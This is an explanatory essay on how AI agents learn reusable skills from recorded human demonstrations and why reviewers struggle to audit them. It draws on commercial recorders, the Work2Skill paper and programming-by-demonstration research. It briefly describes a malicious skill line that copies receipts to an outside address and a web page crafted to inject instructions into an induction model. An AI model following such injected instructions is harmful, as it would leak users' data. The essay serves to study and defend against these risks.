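# Auditing the skills that AI agents learn from human demonstrations

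## What a learned skill is and what reviewing a script relies on

A learned skill is a written procedure that an AI model has derived from a recording of a person doing a task on a computer. An AI agent can later use the procedure to repeat the task with new inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all released tools for making learned skills in the summer of 2026, so people who have never programmed can now own automations that they did not write. Somebody should check such an automation before it is used on real accounts. Programmers check a script mainly by reading it. Reading a learned skill leaves more questions unanswered, even though the text is usually plainer than a script, and this causes most of the difficulty of auditing learned skills.

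The first example in *Record & Replay*, OpenAI's guide to its recorder, is filing an expense claim. A clerk turns on the recorder, opens their employer's expense site, starts a claim for a train ticket, picks a category, types the amount, attaches the receipt and submits the claim. A model then drafts a page of instructions from the recording. The next week, the clerk gives the agent a hotel receipt, and the agent reads the instructions and files the claim.

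An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a mouse, a browser, files or a command line. The demonstration is the clerk's recorded performance, captured as screen images, clicks, typing and sometimes narration. In induction, a model derives the instructions from the demonstration. The executor is the model that later reads those instructions and carries out the task. One model may do both jobs, but OpenAI tells users to start a new thread for each replay, so the executor works mostly from the saved text and the user's latest request.

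In general, a skill is any saved procedure that an agent loads when a task calls for it. People can write skills by hand, and OpenAI's *Using skills* (2026), published two months before the company's recorder came out, describes them as workflows that a person defines once and reuses. A skill is stored as a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description and the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts or reference documents.

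Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* limits a skill's description to 200 characters. The description matters because Claude, Anthropic's model, starts with only the name and description and uses them to judge whether the skill applies. It opens the instructions afterwards if it needs them. Anthropic points skill authors to an open specification for the format, and GitHub lets its Copilot agents load a project's skills from a folder named .claude/skills. One company's model may therefore execute a skill that another company's model wrote.

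### Three recorders

OpenAI launched Record & Replay, a feature of its coding agent Codex, on 18 June 2026, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). While the user works, Codex observes the actions and the window content it needs to learn the workflow. It then drafts a skill that sets out when to use the workflow, the inputs, the steps in order and how to check the result. Codex later uses the skill as "reusable context", in OpenAI's phrase, and completes the task with whatever tools it has at the time. Despite the feature's name, it does not replay the clerk's clicks. It may click through the site itself or use a plugin that the clerk never touched.

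Record & Replay needs a Mac with Computer Use, which lets the model operate desktop apps, and at launch OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. In July OpenAI folded the Codex app into its ChatGPT desktop app, and a Tom's Guide reviewer found that recording also works in ChatGPT Work, the company's agent for office tasks (*ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*). The regional limits probably still hold, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no change to Record & Replay from mid-August to 30 October, although OpenAI opened a related feature, Computer History, to all the excluded regions on 20 August. 9to5Mac reports that Computer History logs everyday activity on the computer and that ChatGPT may suggest turning repeated workflows into skills based on these logs, so a skill may not always start from a deliberate recording.

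Anthropic followed on 21 July, when Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported the launch. Its recorder is in Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app that handles office tasks. The user sends Claude a recording of up to about ten minutes, which includes video of the screen, clicks, typing and voice. Claude then proposes a new skill or changes to an existing one, which the user can accept or dismiss. Anthropic offers the recorder only on Macs, and on its Pro, Max and Team plans but not Free or Enterprise.

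Anthropic also discards the video and audio afterwards and keeps a set of screenshots, which disappear if the user deletes the task. This is sensible for privacy but makes auditing harder. Anthropic encourages users to narrate because speech can explain things the screen doesn't show, such as why they skipped a step. Once the audio is deleted, the only record of that explanation is whatever Claude wrote down.

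Microsoft's Skill Recorder appeared on GitHub at the end of July, judging by Enterprise DNA's *Microsoft's own labs shipped "skill-recorder"*, a vendor's news item that called the project four days old in early August. According to the project description, reproduced in codekk's *skill-recorder*, a desktop app captures clicks, switches between apps and windows, and the pages the user visits. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool then reconstructs the session as an intent plus ordered steps, and builds a skill or an automation for one of three Microsoft agent products (Scout, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio). Users install the app from the project's releases page on GitHub. The uses that Cloud Wars, a trade publication, collected from early commentators include running the resulting skill or automation on a timer, when presumably nobody is watching.

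### Five lines of each

A script is a short program, a list of commands that a computer runs in order. Suppose a programmer at the clerk's company had automated the expense claim in the old way:

```
claim = portal.new_claim(date=receipt.date)
claim.category = "Travel"
claim.amount = receipt.total
claim.attach(receipt.file)
claim.submit(approver="J. Ortiz")
```

A skill for the same job might read like this:

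```
1. Open the expense site and start a claim with the receipt's date.
2. Choose the category that fits the expense.
3. Enter the total from the receipt.
4. Attach the receipt.
5. Check that everything looks right and submit it for approval.
```

Someone reviewing the script line by line relies on four things, usually without thinking about them: the text determines the behaviour, each line has a known meaning, any change to the procedure shows up as a difference between two versions of the file, and the author can explain why each line is there.

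A reviewer can predict much less about what the skill will do than about what the script will do. Given a hotel receipt, the script will always file the claim under Travel. That may be wrong, but the reviewer can see it in advance. With the skill, the executor picks a category during the run. It would probably choose Accommodation if the site offers it, which is better than Travel, but the reviewer can't be sure. The vagueness of line 2 makes the skill useful but also hard to predict, and a reviewer who removes all such vagueness has more or less written the script.

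A script doesn't fully determine what happens when it runs. The word "portal" in the first line refers to a library of other people's code, and the site behind it can change overnight. But a determined reviewer can read the library too, and if the site drops a field that the script needs, the most likely result is an error message and no claim. An executor in the same position can search the page for another way to proceed. Users like that about agents, but it means the skill might do things that aren't written in it.

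Some lines lose more clarity than others when they are written in prose instead of code. "Attach the receipt" is about as clear as its counterpart in code. "Enter the total from the receipt" is less clear than it looks, because a receipt may have a handwritten tip or be in Swiss francs. The script, by contrast, takes whatever value is in one named field, and the reviewer can find out how that field gets its value. In line 5, "looks right" has no fixed meaning, so two careful people could read it and expect different checks.

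SKILL.md is plain text, so any comparison tool will show a change from "fits the expense" to "fits the trip", but it gives little idea of how much the agent's behaviour changes as a result. The behaviour can also change while the file stays the same. OpenAI began rolling out four new models in ChatGPT Work and Codex between 22 September and 26 October 2026. A clerk who switched from one to another during those weeks changed the model that ran every saved skill, and comparing the files would have shown no difference.

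The last of the four, the author's explanation, is only partly available for a learned skill. The programmer who wrote the script chose "Travel" and can defend the choice or admit the mistake. The clerk knows why the train ticket went under Travel, but a model chose the words "the category that fits the expense" during induction, and the clerk may be reading them for the first time. Asking the model afterwards will produce a reason, but it may not be the actual one.

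### Why a skill resists full verification

Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast from a system design perspective in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*. They compare skills with other ways of equipping an agent and conclude that skills "cannot be fully verified before invocation", whereas workflows and typed tools can be. A workflow in their sense is a fixed graph of steps, and a typed tool is a function with a declared format for its inputs and outputs. An office script is close to a workflow, though not quite the same.

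Their formal definition helps locate the gap. It gives a skill six components, s = (A, I, C, T, π, E). A is the condition that activates the skill, I is the set of instructions, C describes the circumstances in which the skill applies, T is the set of tools it can use, π (the "policy") is how control passes from step to step, and E is the intended effect. When the skill runs, the agent's next state is π(x, I, T), where x is its current state. That state consists of the conversation so far, the agent's memory, what it observes on the screen, its tool results and its goals.

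Only some of these elements are written down for the expense skill. I is the five lines. E is only outlined, as a submitted claim. C is missing, since nobody wrote down whether the skill is meant for foreign receipts or for claims on a colleague's behalf. T depends on what the agent has available that day. A is in the short description at the top of the file, and the agent applies it by judgement. According to Microsoft's *Use Agent Skills with GitHub Copilot*, the agent decides when a skill is relevant to a request. A script, by contrast, runs because a person or another program called it.

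The largest omission is π. Badhe and colleagues count it as part of the skill, which is reasonable when the skill is mostly code. It is less reasonable for five lines of prose, because the executor supplies nearly all the control flow (what counts as a fit, when to go back, when to stop and ask). The reviewer has I and tries to predict π(x, I, T) without knowing x, with only a rough idea of T, and with a π that belongs to somebody else's model.

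### Intention and harm

An auditor of a learned skill has two separate questions to answer: whether the skill does what its author (the person who gave the demonstration) meant, and whether it can do harm.

Harmful instructions and wrongly learned ones call for different evidence. If the expense skill had a sixth line telling the executor to send a copy of every receipt to an outside address "for backup", a reviewer who knew nothing about the clerk would question it. An automated scanner might flag it too, because few legitimate expense procedures need such a step. Suppose instead that line 2 reads "Choose Travel" because the clerk chose Travel for a train receipt and the model treated that choice as a rule. The line looks harmless, and in some companies it would be correct. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know what the clerk had in mind, which the file does not record.

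The sixth line is malicious, which is the typical danger of a skill that a stranger wrote and published. "Choose Travel" is an honest error, the typical fault in a skill that someone recorded for their own use. Much of the available checking looks for malice. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced a scanner that checks third-party skills for malicious content when someone uploads or edits them. It offers the scanner to Enterprise plans, which are among the plans that cannot record skills. The scanner is a reasonable way to guard against malice, but it does very little to help the clerk.

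The two questions overlap. An honest error can cause real damage, such as when an agent sends a calendar invitation to the wrong person because two contacts share a name. Tom's Guide's reviewer gives this example as a reason to keep human approval before sending. A recorded skill can also change category when it is shared. Anthropic lets users share recorded skills like any others, and a colleague who receives one is like somebody installing a stranger's package, and also hasn't seen the demonstration.

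Still, a safeguard against harm can fail to ensure that a skill does what was intended. Badhe and colleagues let a skill activate only if the current context permits all the tools it declares. This rule could stop the sixth line if the context gives the skill no way to send email, but it could not stop the skill from choosing the wrong category, because filing a claim under Travel uses the same site, form and button as filing it under Accommodation.

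The text of a skill is still easy to read. In its launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, OpenAI promises an "inspectable, editable skill", which is a fair description. The clerk can read all five lines, which many clerks could not do with the script, and can rewrite line 2 in a few seconds. But the clerk cannot tell from the text how the executor will apply line 2 to a hotel bill that includes dinner, or whether it will split the bill in two, and may not have decided what it should do.

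## How a recording is turned into a skill

To write the five lines of the clerk's expense skill, a model had to infer what each click meant and which details belonged to the procedure rather than to one train ticket. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what their recorders capture, but say little about how a model turns a recording into the text of a skill. *Work2Skill*, an October 2026 paper from universities in China and Singapore and a Shanghai company, documents the whole process for its own system, including the recorder's default settings and the model's prompts. Commercial recorders may work differently, so the paper's numbers don't apply to them, but they still have to solve the same problems.

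### What the recorder captures

The recorder is a Mac app that films a chosen region of the screen and logs mouse and keyboard activity. It can also record work on a remote Linux desktop that the Mac displays. Anything outside the region, such as a travel policy open on a second monitor, does not appear in the video. Full keystroke logging is off by default, presumably for privacy, so the log shows ordinary typing only as aggregate typing events.

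The raw log records a click only as a position on the screen. To identify what the user clicked, the recorder reads accessibility data, which programs publish so that screen readers can describe an interface to blind users. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, describes this data as a tree in which each node holds information about one element, such as whether it is a button or a checkbox, its current state and its position on the screen. With this data, a click can be recorded as "Left Click push button - Calendar", an example from one of *Work2Skill*'s records.

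A control has a name only if the app's developers gave it one, and they often don't. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports that in a 2024 dataset of Android apps, 57.27% of the elements that needed a description had one, but only 27.21% of input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes and pickers, did. A clerk would use these controls to enter an amount or a category. The figures for desktop apps could be better or worse, but the same kinds of gap exist there. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system that operates desktop apps through accessibility data, reports that some controls expose a role but no name, and that the data can also be wrong or out of date. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that parts of the Mac's System Settings have no accessibility tree.

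If a click has no named control, the model has to identify the target from the picture. This is easy for a large button labelled Submit and much harder for a small icon in a row of similar ones. A wrong guess will look the same in SKILL.md as a correct one.

### Matching clicks, names and images

The recorder then puts everything on the video's timeline, so that a model can see what was on the screen at each click. For a remote Linux desktop, this means reconciling two computers' clocks, and the software will not record if they differ by more than two seconds. This tolerance is loose for filling in forms, since a practised clerk can choose a category and be typing the amount two seconds later. *Work2Skill* does not report how large the error is in practice.

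To name the target of a click, the software searches for elements whose outline contains the click. On Linux it prefers named interactive controls, then other named elements, so a click on a nameless icon inside a named toolbar could be recorded as a click on the toolbar. If the search finds nothing, the software can take a name from the nearest specific accessibility event within three seconds, which may belong to the user's previous or next action. The record notes where such a name came from and how far it was in time from the click, so an auditor who has the recording can look for these cases. Typing doesn't trigger a search on Linux, so if the user moves between fields with the Tab key, the text may be recorded without the name of the field it was typed into.

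The recorder also saves still images around clicks, hotkeys, window switches and similar events. After an action, it waits for the screen to settle. If the wait runs out, it either saves the current screen with a flag for review or saves nothing. The defaults allow at most two result images per action and 64 images per session, with exceptions for the start and end of a recording and for moments that the user marks. Suppose the expense site shows a warning about old receipts for one second. The still images may show the form before and after the warning but miss the warning itself. The video contains it, but this only helps if the model looks at the right second.

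### The evidence folder

Each demonstration becomes a folder containing a written task instruction, an ordered list of actions, an index and, when available, the key log, images and video. The software condenses the recording. In one restaurant booking, it reduced 176 input events to 37 action records and 23 exported images. For adjacent stretches of typing, the export keeps only the last frame and a combined note of the keys. If a clerk typed the gross amount, reconsidered and typed the net amount, the export would keep a single image showing the net amount, although the change of mind may have been the most instructive moment in the recording.

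The written instruction makes the model's job much easier. The model has to read it first and treat it as authoritative, and it states the goal in full because the tasks come from benchmarks. A clerk who just turns on a recorder may never say what the claim is for or when the procedure applies. *Work2Skill* therefore tests the easier half of the problem, in which the model is given the person's goal and has to learn how they achieved it. The researchers also discarded demonstrations that left out key operations or ended in the wrong state, whereas nobody screens ordinary office recordings for such mistakes.

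### Writing the skill

The induction model works as an agent with tools for reading files, opening up to 20 images at a time and sampling the video. It writes the skill as it examines the recording. Its instructions require it to read the task first and to inspect images from the beginning, the critical points and the end, but otherwise it chooses what to look at. If a sentence in its draft is based on an unclear click, it can go back to those seconds of video and revise. This design is sensible because a long recording takes up too much of a model's context, and frames selected in advance may not include the one that matters.

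Models that can open the video often look at little of it. By default, the main video tool returns one frame every five seconds. For the restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 looked at 22 images and 20 different frames from a 156-second video, or about one frame every eight seconds. Other models hardly opened the video. On the office tasks, GPT-5.5 sampled video about twice per task, Claude Opus 4.8 about once every four tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, about once every fifty. Claude and Qwen therefore probably missed anything that the stills didn't show, even though it was in the folder.

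The model also has to separate the procedure from details specific to one recording. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) gives a small example in which a user makes a slide title bold and sets its size to 36 points. In a flat list of actions, the size appears as the typed text "36". In a structured version of the same recording, it becomes a parameter called font_size, to be filled in on each run, while the keystroke for bold stays fixed. The keystrokes alone don't determine which setting should vary, so in *Work2Skill* the model decides.

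Under a long writing policy, the model must replace names, dates and other one-off values with descriptions that depend on the task, while keeping formulas, thresholds and required order. It must not turn one observed value into a universal requirement, so a model that followed the policy would not write "Choose Travel" after seeing one train ticket. If the evidence leaves a question open, the model should write a check or state a limitation. It should also leave out retries and idle actions that teach nothing about recovery, but even a careful model can misjudge these. A clerk who reopens the receipt before submitting may be checking the total or may have clicked by accident, and the recording looks the same either way.

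### The final checks

The model can finish only by calling a tool that validates its output. The tool checks that the model read the task file, that every skill has a proper header and some text, and that the model read each skill back after last changing it. It also warns about fixed screen coordinates, local file paths and timestamps. If the checks pass, it stores a hash of each skill (a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does) and a list of the source files that the model inspected.

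*Work2Skill* states that these checks "do not verify skill correctness or task success". The system never runs a candidate skill during induction or uses test results to revise one. An auditor should therefore treat a newly induced skill as an untested draft, even if it passes validation. "Choose Travel" would pass, and so would a version of the expense skill that omits attaching the receipt. Code enforces the file format and the order of certain tool calls, but the model is only asked to stay faithful to the evidence and generalise sensibly.

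The stored list of files is useful, but it doesn't connect any sentence of the skill to the image or action it was based on. A reviewer who doubts line 2 has to search the recording for the reason for it.

These errors are all accidental, but a recording could also introduce malicious instructions. For instance, a web page on the clerk's screen might contain text written to manipulate AI models, and the induction model might mistake it for part of the procedure. The final checks would not stop this either, and the paper's experiments don't cover it.

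### How well the skills work

*Work2Skill*'s dataset has 350 demonstrations totaling about 8.5 hours. Of these, 64 cover office and everyday tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal computer work, and 286 cover general desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified. Four models attempted the tasks, each using skills that it had itself derived from the demonstrations. The model received the task instruction and the skill's text but not the recording, and the benchmarks' own evaluators graded the result. The researchers also wrote a variant of each office task and tested the existing skills on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks that earned full marks, first without a skill and then with one.

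| Executor | 64 office tasks | 64 changed variants | 286 desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.44 → 48.44 | 37.50 → 46.88 | 70.98 → 78.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.19 → 50.00 | 45.31 → 54.69 | 77.97 → 79.37 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.38 → 20.31 | 12.50 → 21.88 | 32.17 → 36.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.25 → 12.50 | 6.25 → 12.50 | 26.92 → 32.52 |

Skills helped all four models on every set of tasks. Each model gained more on the office tasks, which depend more on one person's circumstances, than on the desktop tasks, where Opus 4.8 completed only four more tasks out of 286. GPT-5.5 had the most impressive result, going from 15 full successes to 31 on the office tasks.

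It also means that GPT-5.5 fell short of full marks on 33 of 64 tasks, even though each skill came from a successful demonstration of the same task. Its average score was 85.27 out of 100, so those 33 tasks must have averaged about 71, and the typical failure was a task mostly done. Such failures are a serious problem in an office because people notice a claim submitted without its receipt later than an automation that stops with an error. The scores don't separate faults in the skill from faults in its execution. Both probably contribute, since Qwen3.5-9B got full marks on only 14% of the office tasks even with skills that GPT-5.5 had written.

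The changed variants test whether a skill works beyond its original example. In one, a flight to New York on a Friday evening with a seat on the left became a flight to Philadelphia on a Tuesday morning with a seat on the right. Average scores on the variants were 3.93 to 8.64 points higher with a skill than without one, depending on the executor. For GPT-5.5, the gain in full successes was 9.38 points, compared with 25 on the original tasks, mainly because without a skill it did better on the variants than on the originals. With a skill, it did about equally well on both.

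This is decent evidence that the skills aren't just replays, but weaker evidence that they contain the right general rules. Every variant stays within the same application, and the executor is prompted to give the user's instruction priority and not to assume values from the recording. A skill with New York written into it could still pass, because the executor would take Philadelphia from the new request. The mistake would matter when the request leaves out the value, as when the clerk hands over a hotel receipt without mentioning a category. The demonstrations were also short, averaging about two minutes for the office tasks and 80 seconds for the desktop ones, well under the limit of Anthropic's recorder.

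### When evidence is missing

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 write skills for the office tasks after removing one type of evidence at a time, either the indexed still images, the descriptions derived from accessibility data, or the key logs. Each removal lowered the average score by 5.02 to 10.63 points and the rate of full success by 14.06 to 21.88 points. With only 64 tasks, small differences between the conditions mean little, but even the smallest drop in full successes was nine tasks.

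The worst results are close to those with no skill. Without the stills, the average score drops to 74.64, about the same as the 74.73 GPT-5.5 scored with no skill. The video remained in the folder, so the model could have recovered much of what the stills showed, but evidently it didn't. Without the key logs, GPT-5.5 fully solved 17 tasks, compared with 15 with no skill. The missing logs may only partly explain that result, because this condition also removed the captions and click markers from the images.

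Ordinary users will often lack the same evidence. A privacy-conscious person would switch off keystroke logging first, and whether a recording includes the names of controls depends on the app. A skill written from little evidence can look as complete as any other, and a SKILL.md file doesn't have to list the evidence the model had. An auditor should find out what that evidence was before reading the skill closely.

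### Pipelines with a fixed order

Other systems process a recording in a fixed sequence of stages. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first cleans the log by merging keystrokes into words and removing stray clicks. It then marks each click with a red cross on a screenshot and a close-up. For each step, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, describes what is visible, what the user intends, what the action is and what should happen next. The model gets a summary of up to three earlier steps and nothing about later ones.

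In Zhang and colleagues' example, the user types "GITHUB" into a search bar, and the model adds that the user wants to find and possibly open the GitHub Desktop app. This is a reasonable guess, but the user never stated it. The system uses no accessibility data, so it also has to infer from the image what each control is.

*Demo2Tutorial* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to compare the screen before and after each action and describe the difference. A planner groups the described actions into steps and chapters, and a critic model sends weak drafts back. The average recording, 40 seconds long, shrinks from 1,208 frames to about 13 actions and then to fewer than four tutorial steps.

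With so much compression, some losses are inevitable, and Bai, Chen and colleagues' *Supplementary of Demo2Tutorial* (2026) shows two serious ones. In the first, a person inserted a worksheet in Excel and also deleted one, but the planner omitted the deletion. In the second, a person applied PowerPoint's Morph transition, but the model that describes the actions mislabeled it as Fade. The finished tutorial is about Fade from its title to its last step. Because its text is consistent, only the screenshots reveal the error, and a reviewer with a text-only SKILL.md could not detect it.

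An agent that can return to the recording has a better chance of noticing such a slip, and *Work2Skill* did outperform both pipelines. GPT-5.5 fully solved 48.44% of the office tasks with Work2Skill's skills and 37.50% with text from either pipeline. Opus 4.8 did worse with ShowUI-Aloha's text than with no help (34.38% against 42.19%), so bad guidance can be worse than none. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers used only the action descriptions from ShowUI-Aloha and removed the images from Demo2Tutorial, even though Bai and colleagues had found that the text of their tutorials barely helps an agent without the pictures.

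A more controlled experiment changed only the induction prompt. One version let the model choose the order of work and the other prescribed it, but both allowed further inspection. Letting the model choose led to four more full successes on the 64 office tasks and used 12.7% more tokens. Freedom to explore seems to help, though less than starting with good evidence.

Some available tools are simpler than any of these research systems. Cua, which provides isolated computers for agents, has a recipe called *Record a demonstration -> create a skill*. It takes a frame at each input event, has a small model caption every step, and writes SKILL.md. The recipe keeps the video and event log beside the skill but doesn't mention a stage for revising it.

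### Asking the person who knows

*OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Baidu and a Chinese power-engineering company that learns standard operating procedures, the fixed routines of a profession. The system records a demonstration and has a model describe each step, much as the fixed pipelines do. Before the skill runs, the user marks which recorded values are variables and adds rules that the screen can't show, such as clearing a field before typing in it. During execution, the system compares the screen after each step with the one from the demonstration. If they differ in a way that matters, the user can continue, retry or stop.

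For the expense skill, this would let the clerk say whether the category should always be Travel or was only right for a train ticket. It is the most direct remedy for an accidental misreading, because the one person who knows the answer makes the decision. The clerk still has to realise that the category is worth marking.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power plants. Given only the instruction, three models completed one, two and three of the tasks. With the procedure, each completed all five. When the researchers gave the weakest model the raw recording without the step descriptions, it completed two. Each result is the best of three attempts, so a model may have failed a task twice and still be credited with completing it. Five tasks are also too few to judge how reliable the procedures are.

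The corrections an expert made along the way are more informative. In some trials, the model kept a value from the recorded instructions or earlier inputs even though the user had specified a different one, so the expert added a rule that the user's value takes priority. In others, the model clicked the wrong arrow when raising or lowering a number, so the expert added an explanation of what each arrow does. Few reviewers would have predicted either fault from the text of the procedure. The expert found them by running the procedure and watching the model, a step that *Work2Skill* leaves out of induction.

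## Why one demonstration fits many procedures

Even a complete and accurate recording shows only what a person did, not the rule they were following, and many rules would usually have led to the same clicks. In *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) give the example of a user who opens a newly created file named expenses.doc. This action fits both "open the file named expenses.doc" and "open the most recently created file". The next day, following the two instructions may open different files, and the recording contains no evidence for one over the other.

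Researchers in programming by demonstration have tried for decades to let people program a computer by showing it what to do, and they know this problem well. In a survey of low-code programming, Hirzel (2022) calls a single demonstration "an inherently ambiguous specification". The general term is underdetermination, meaning the evidence fits more than one answer.

Lau and colleagues define the set of remaining answers precisely. Let H be all the procedures that a learning system can express. Each example in the demonstrations D is a pair (i, o), where i is the situation before the user's action and o is the situation after it. A procedure h is consistent with the example if h(i) = o. The version space is the set of procedures consistent with every example:

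VS = {h ∈ H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D}

A new example can shrink the set of procedures that fit the demonstrations, but never enlarge it. The ambiguity stops mattering when only one procedure is left, or when all the remaining procedures would do the same thing in every case that comes up.

### One approved invoice

Suppose a clerk starts recording, approves one invoice from a list and stops recording. The invoice is in the top row, comes from a supplier called Acme, is for less than 500 euros and is due this week. To keep the example small, suppose the learner considers only rules that approve an invoice if certain facts are true of it, and that a rule can require all, some or none of these four. Each fact is either in the rule or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules, from the strictest, which requires all four facts, to the loosest, which requires none and approves every invoice.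 All 16 would have approved the recorded invoice, so the recording eliminates none of them.

The clerk then approves a second invoice, which is also under 500 euros and due this week but comes from another supplier and is further down the list. This eliminates every rule that requires Acme or the top row. Four rules are left, and they treat other invoices very differently:

| Remaining rule | €300, due next month | €900, due this week | €900, due next month |
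|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | approve | approve | approve |
| Approve if under €500 | approve | don't approve | don't approve |
| Approve if due this week | don't approve | approve | don't approve |
| Approve if both | don't approve | don't approve | don't approve |

If all the approved invoices have k of the four facts in common, 2^k rules still fit. "Approve everything" is always one of them, however many approvals the clerk records, and more approvals can leave it as the only one. For example, if the third approved invoice is for 900 euros and due next month, no other rule fits, although the clerk may have been checking for something outside the four facts, such as a matching purchase order. Learning "approve everything" would be an honest error, but the skill would also pay fraudulent invoices.

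A refusal eliminates every rule that would have approved the refused invoice. Refusing the €900 invoice due next month eliminates only "approve everything", while refusing the €300 one also eliminates "approve if under €500". Refusals of invoices that nearly qualified are therefore the most useful to record. But a recording of routine work may not contain a clear refusal. If the clerk scrolls past an invoice, they may have rejected it or just not got to it yet.

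A stated reason can also narrow the possible rules, without a second invoice. If the clerk says "I'm approving this because it's under 500", that eliminates every rule without that condition, including "approve everything". This leaves 8 of the 16 rules that fit the first approval, or 2 of the 4 that still fit after the second.

Real procedures are harder to infer than this. An invoice for 430 euros is under 450, 500 and 1,000, and the recording doesn't show which limit the clerk had in mind, if any. The rule may also have exceptions, or depend on an email that the clerk read before starting to record.

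### Ranking, questions and previews

SMARTedit, a text editor built at the University of Washington around 2000, dealt with the ambiguity explicitly. In *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, Lau, Wolfman and colleagues describe a user who deletes a comment from a web page's code by pressing the delete key fifteen times. The user might want to delete exactly fifteen characters each time, but more likely wants to delete everything up to the marker that closes the comment.

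SMARTedit kept every procedure that fitted the demonstration and gave each a probability. Its designers set the probabilities partly by judging what users usually want, so moving to the next row was rated more likely than moving to row 5. To choose an action, the editor ran all the remaining procedures on the current text and added up the probabilities of those that produced the same result. After one demonstration, it correctly predicted the next cursor movement with a probability of 40% and the next deletion with a probability of 27%. The user could press a "Try another guess" button to see the next most likely result. The editor also struck through text before deleting it, because an earlier version that deleted without warning had confused people.

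A system can assign 100% probability to the next step while several procedures are still possible. After the user accepted the predictions for a second comment, the probability of the next movement rose to 100% because all the remaining procedures agreed on it. There were still four of them, which searched for the first one, two, three or four characters of the marker that opens a comment. The first character also opens every ordinary formatting tag, so the shortest search could stop in the wrong place on another page.

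Programming by example is closely related to learning from demonstrations, but the user supplies only the desired results, not the steps. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the work behind FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. The user types a few results in a column and the software fills in the rest. It ranks simpler candidate programs above more complicated ones, runs all of them on each row, and highlights the cells where their results differ. This is a good design because it directs the user's attention to the rows where the ambiguity affects the result.

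Highlighting reveals disagreements only among the rules that a system can express. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to total the visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures" and gave the tool some examples. All the answers were right, but when Gulwani looked at the program, he found that it picked out the picture pages by counting the slashes in their addresses. Those addresses happened to have six, and the others had fewer. A page directly inside the pictures folder would have had five, so the program would have missed it. The tool couldn't have offered the rule the colleague had in mind, because nobody had added the word "pictures" to the patterns it could use.

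Gulwani argues that a spreadsheet tool doesn't have to find the correct rule if the remaining candidates agree on the rows in the sheet. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet, where all the rows are already there. But a learned skill will run on invoices that don't exist yet, so nobody can check in advance whether the remaining rules agree on them.

### Reading the inferred rule

Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Program Synthesis* that letting users read the inferred program may not be enough. They had worked on such tools, mostly at Microsoft, and found that ranking the candidate programs helps a lot but "is not a complete solution", since thousands can remain after each round of examples. Checking the results is easy in a small sheet but cumbersome or impossible in a large one. Reading the program didn't give people enough confidence either, even if they knew how to program,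 because the programs were hard to read and users weren't sure what they wanted in unusual cases they hadn't seen yet.

The first reason applies much less to a SKILL.md file, which is written in ordinary language, but the second applies just as much. A clerk can understand "approve invoices under 500 euros that are due this week" and still not know whether that rule is right for two 400-euro invoices that the same supplier sent on the same day. Le and colleagues were writing about program code and relied on their own observations and one user study, so their argument doesn't establish how well people review prose. Still, it explains why clearer text solves only part of the problem.

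CoScripter, an older system from IBM, used something close to a SKILL.md file. It recorded what a user did on the web as a bulleted list of plain-language steps, which anyone could edit and a parser interpreted at each run. Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, reports that the designers chose plain text so that users could read the steps and trust them. But when the parser misread a step in the middle, the rest of the script usually went wrong while the system still reported success, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

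Le and colleagues address this by having the software ask the user questions. A component called the hypothesizer compares the remaining candidates and looks for the question whose answer would best separate them. To avoid pestering the user, it asks only if the expected benefit is above a threshold. In the invoice example, four questions after the first approval would be enough. The software would ask whether the clerk would also have approved the invoice if it had been lower in the list, if it had come from another supplier, if it had been over 500 euros, and if it had been due later. Each answer halves the number of rules, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

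This works because the software can compare a list of candidate procedures. A language model writing a SKILL.md file normally produces one procedure without listing the alternatives. It can still generate good questions, and probably should, but no calculation shows that those questions are the ones that matter.

Some questions are also premature. In *DiLogics*, Pu, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out that users may not know all the cases when they create an automation. Their system automates data entry on websites, and when it meets a step unlike any it has seen, it asks the user to demonstrate what to do. Such a system would not ask the clerk about duplicate invoices until a pair arrived. But it would have to recognise the case as new, and a duplicate invoice looks much like any other invoice.

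Previews can help people work out what they want. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for programming instructors who correct AI-written feedback to students. A correction shows what should change but not when to make that change again, so the tool proposes a "when-then" rule and shows the instructor where it would apply. In a study with 16 instructors, the final feedback met 91% of the instructors' own criteria, compared with 57% when they used a plain-language version of the tool. The two versions differed in several ways, so the preview may account for only part of the difference in results.

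### One recording and three scores

The restaurant booking in *Work2Skill* shows how much written procedures from the same recording can vary. The user wanted a table for ten at Cotogna the following Friday. The agent also had to look up three other nearby restaurants in case Cotogna was full and mark the top two as favourites before confirming the booking with a note about the party. ShowUI-Aloha, Demo2Tutorial and Work2Skill's own method each turned the recording into text. GPT-5.5 then attempted the task with each text, scoring 55 out of 100 with each of the first two and 100 with Work2Skill's.

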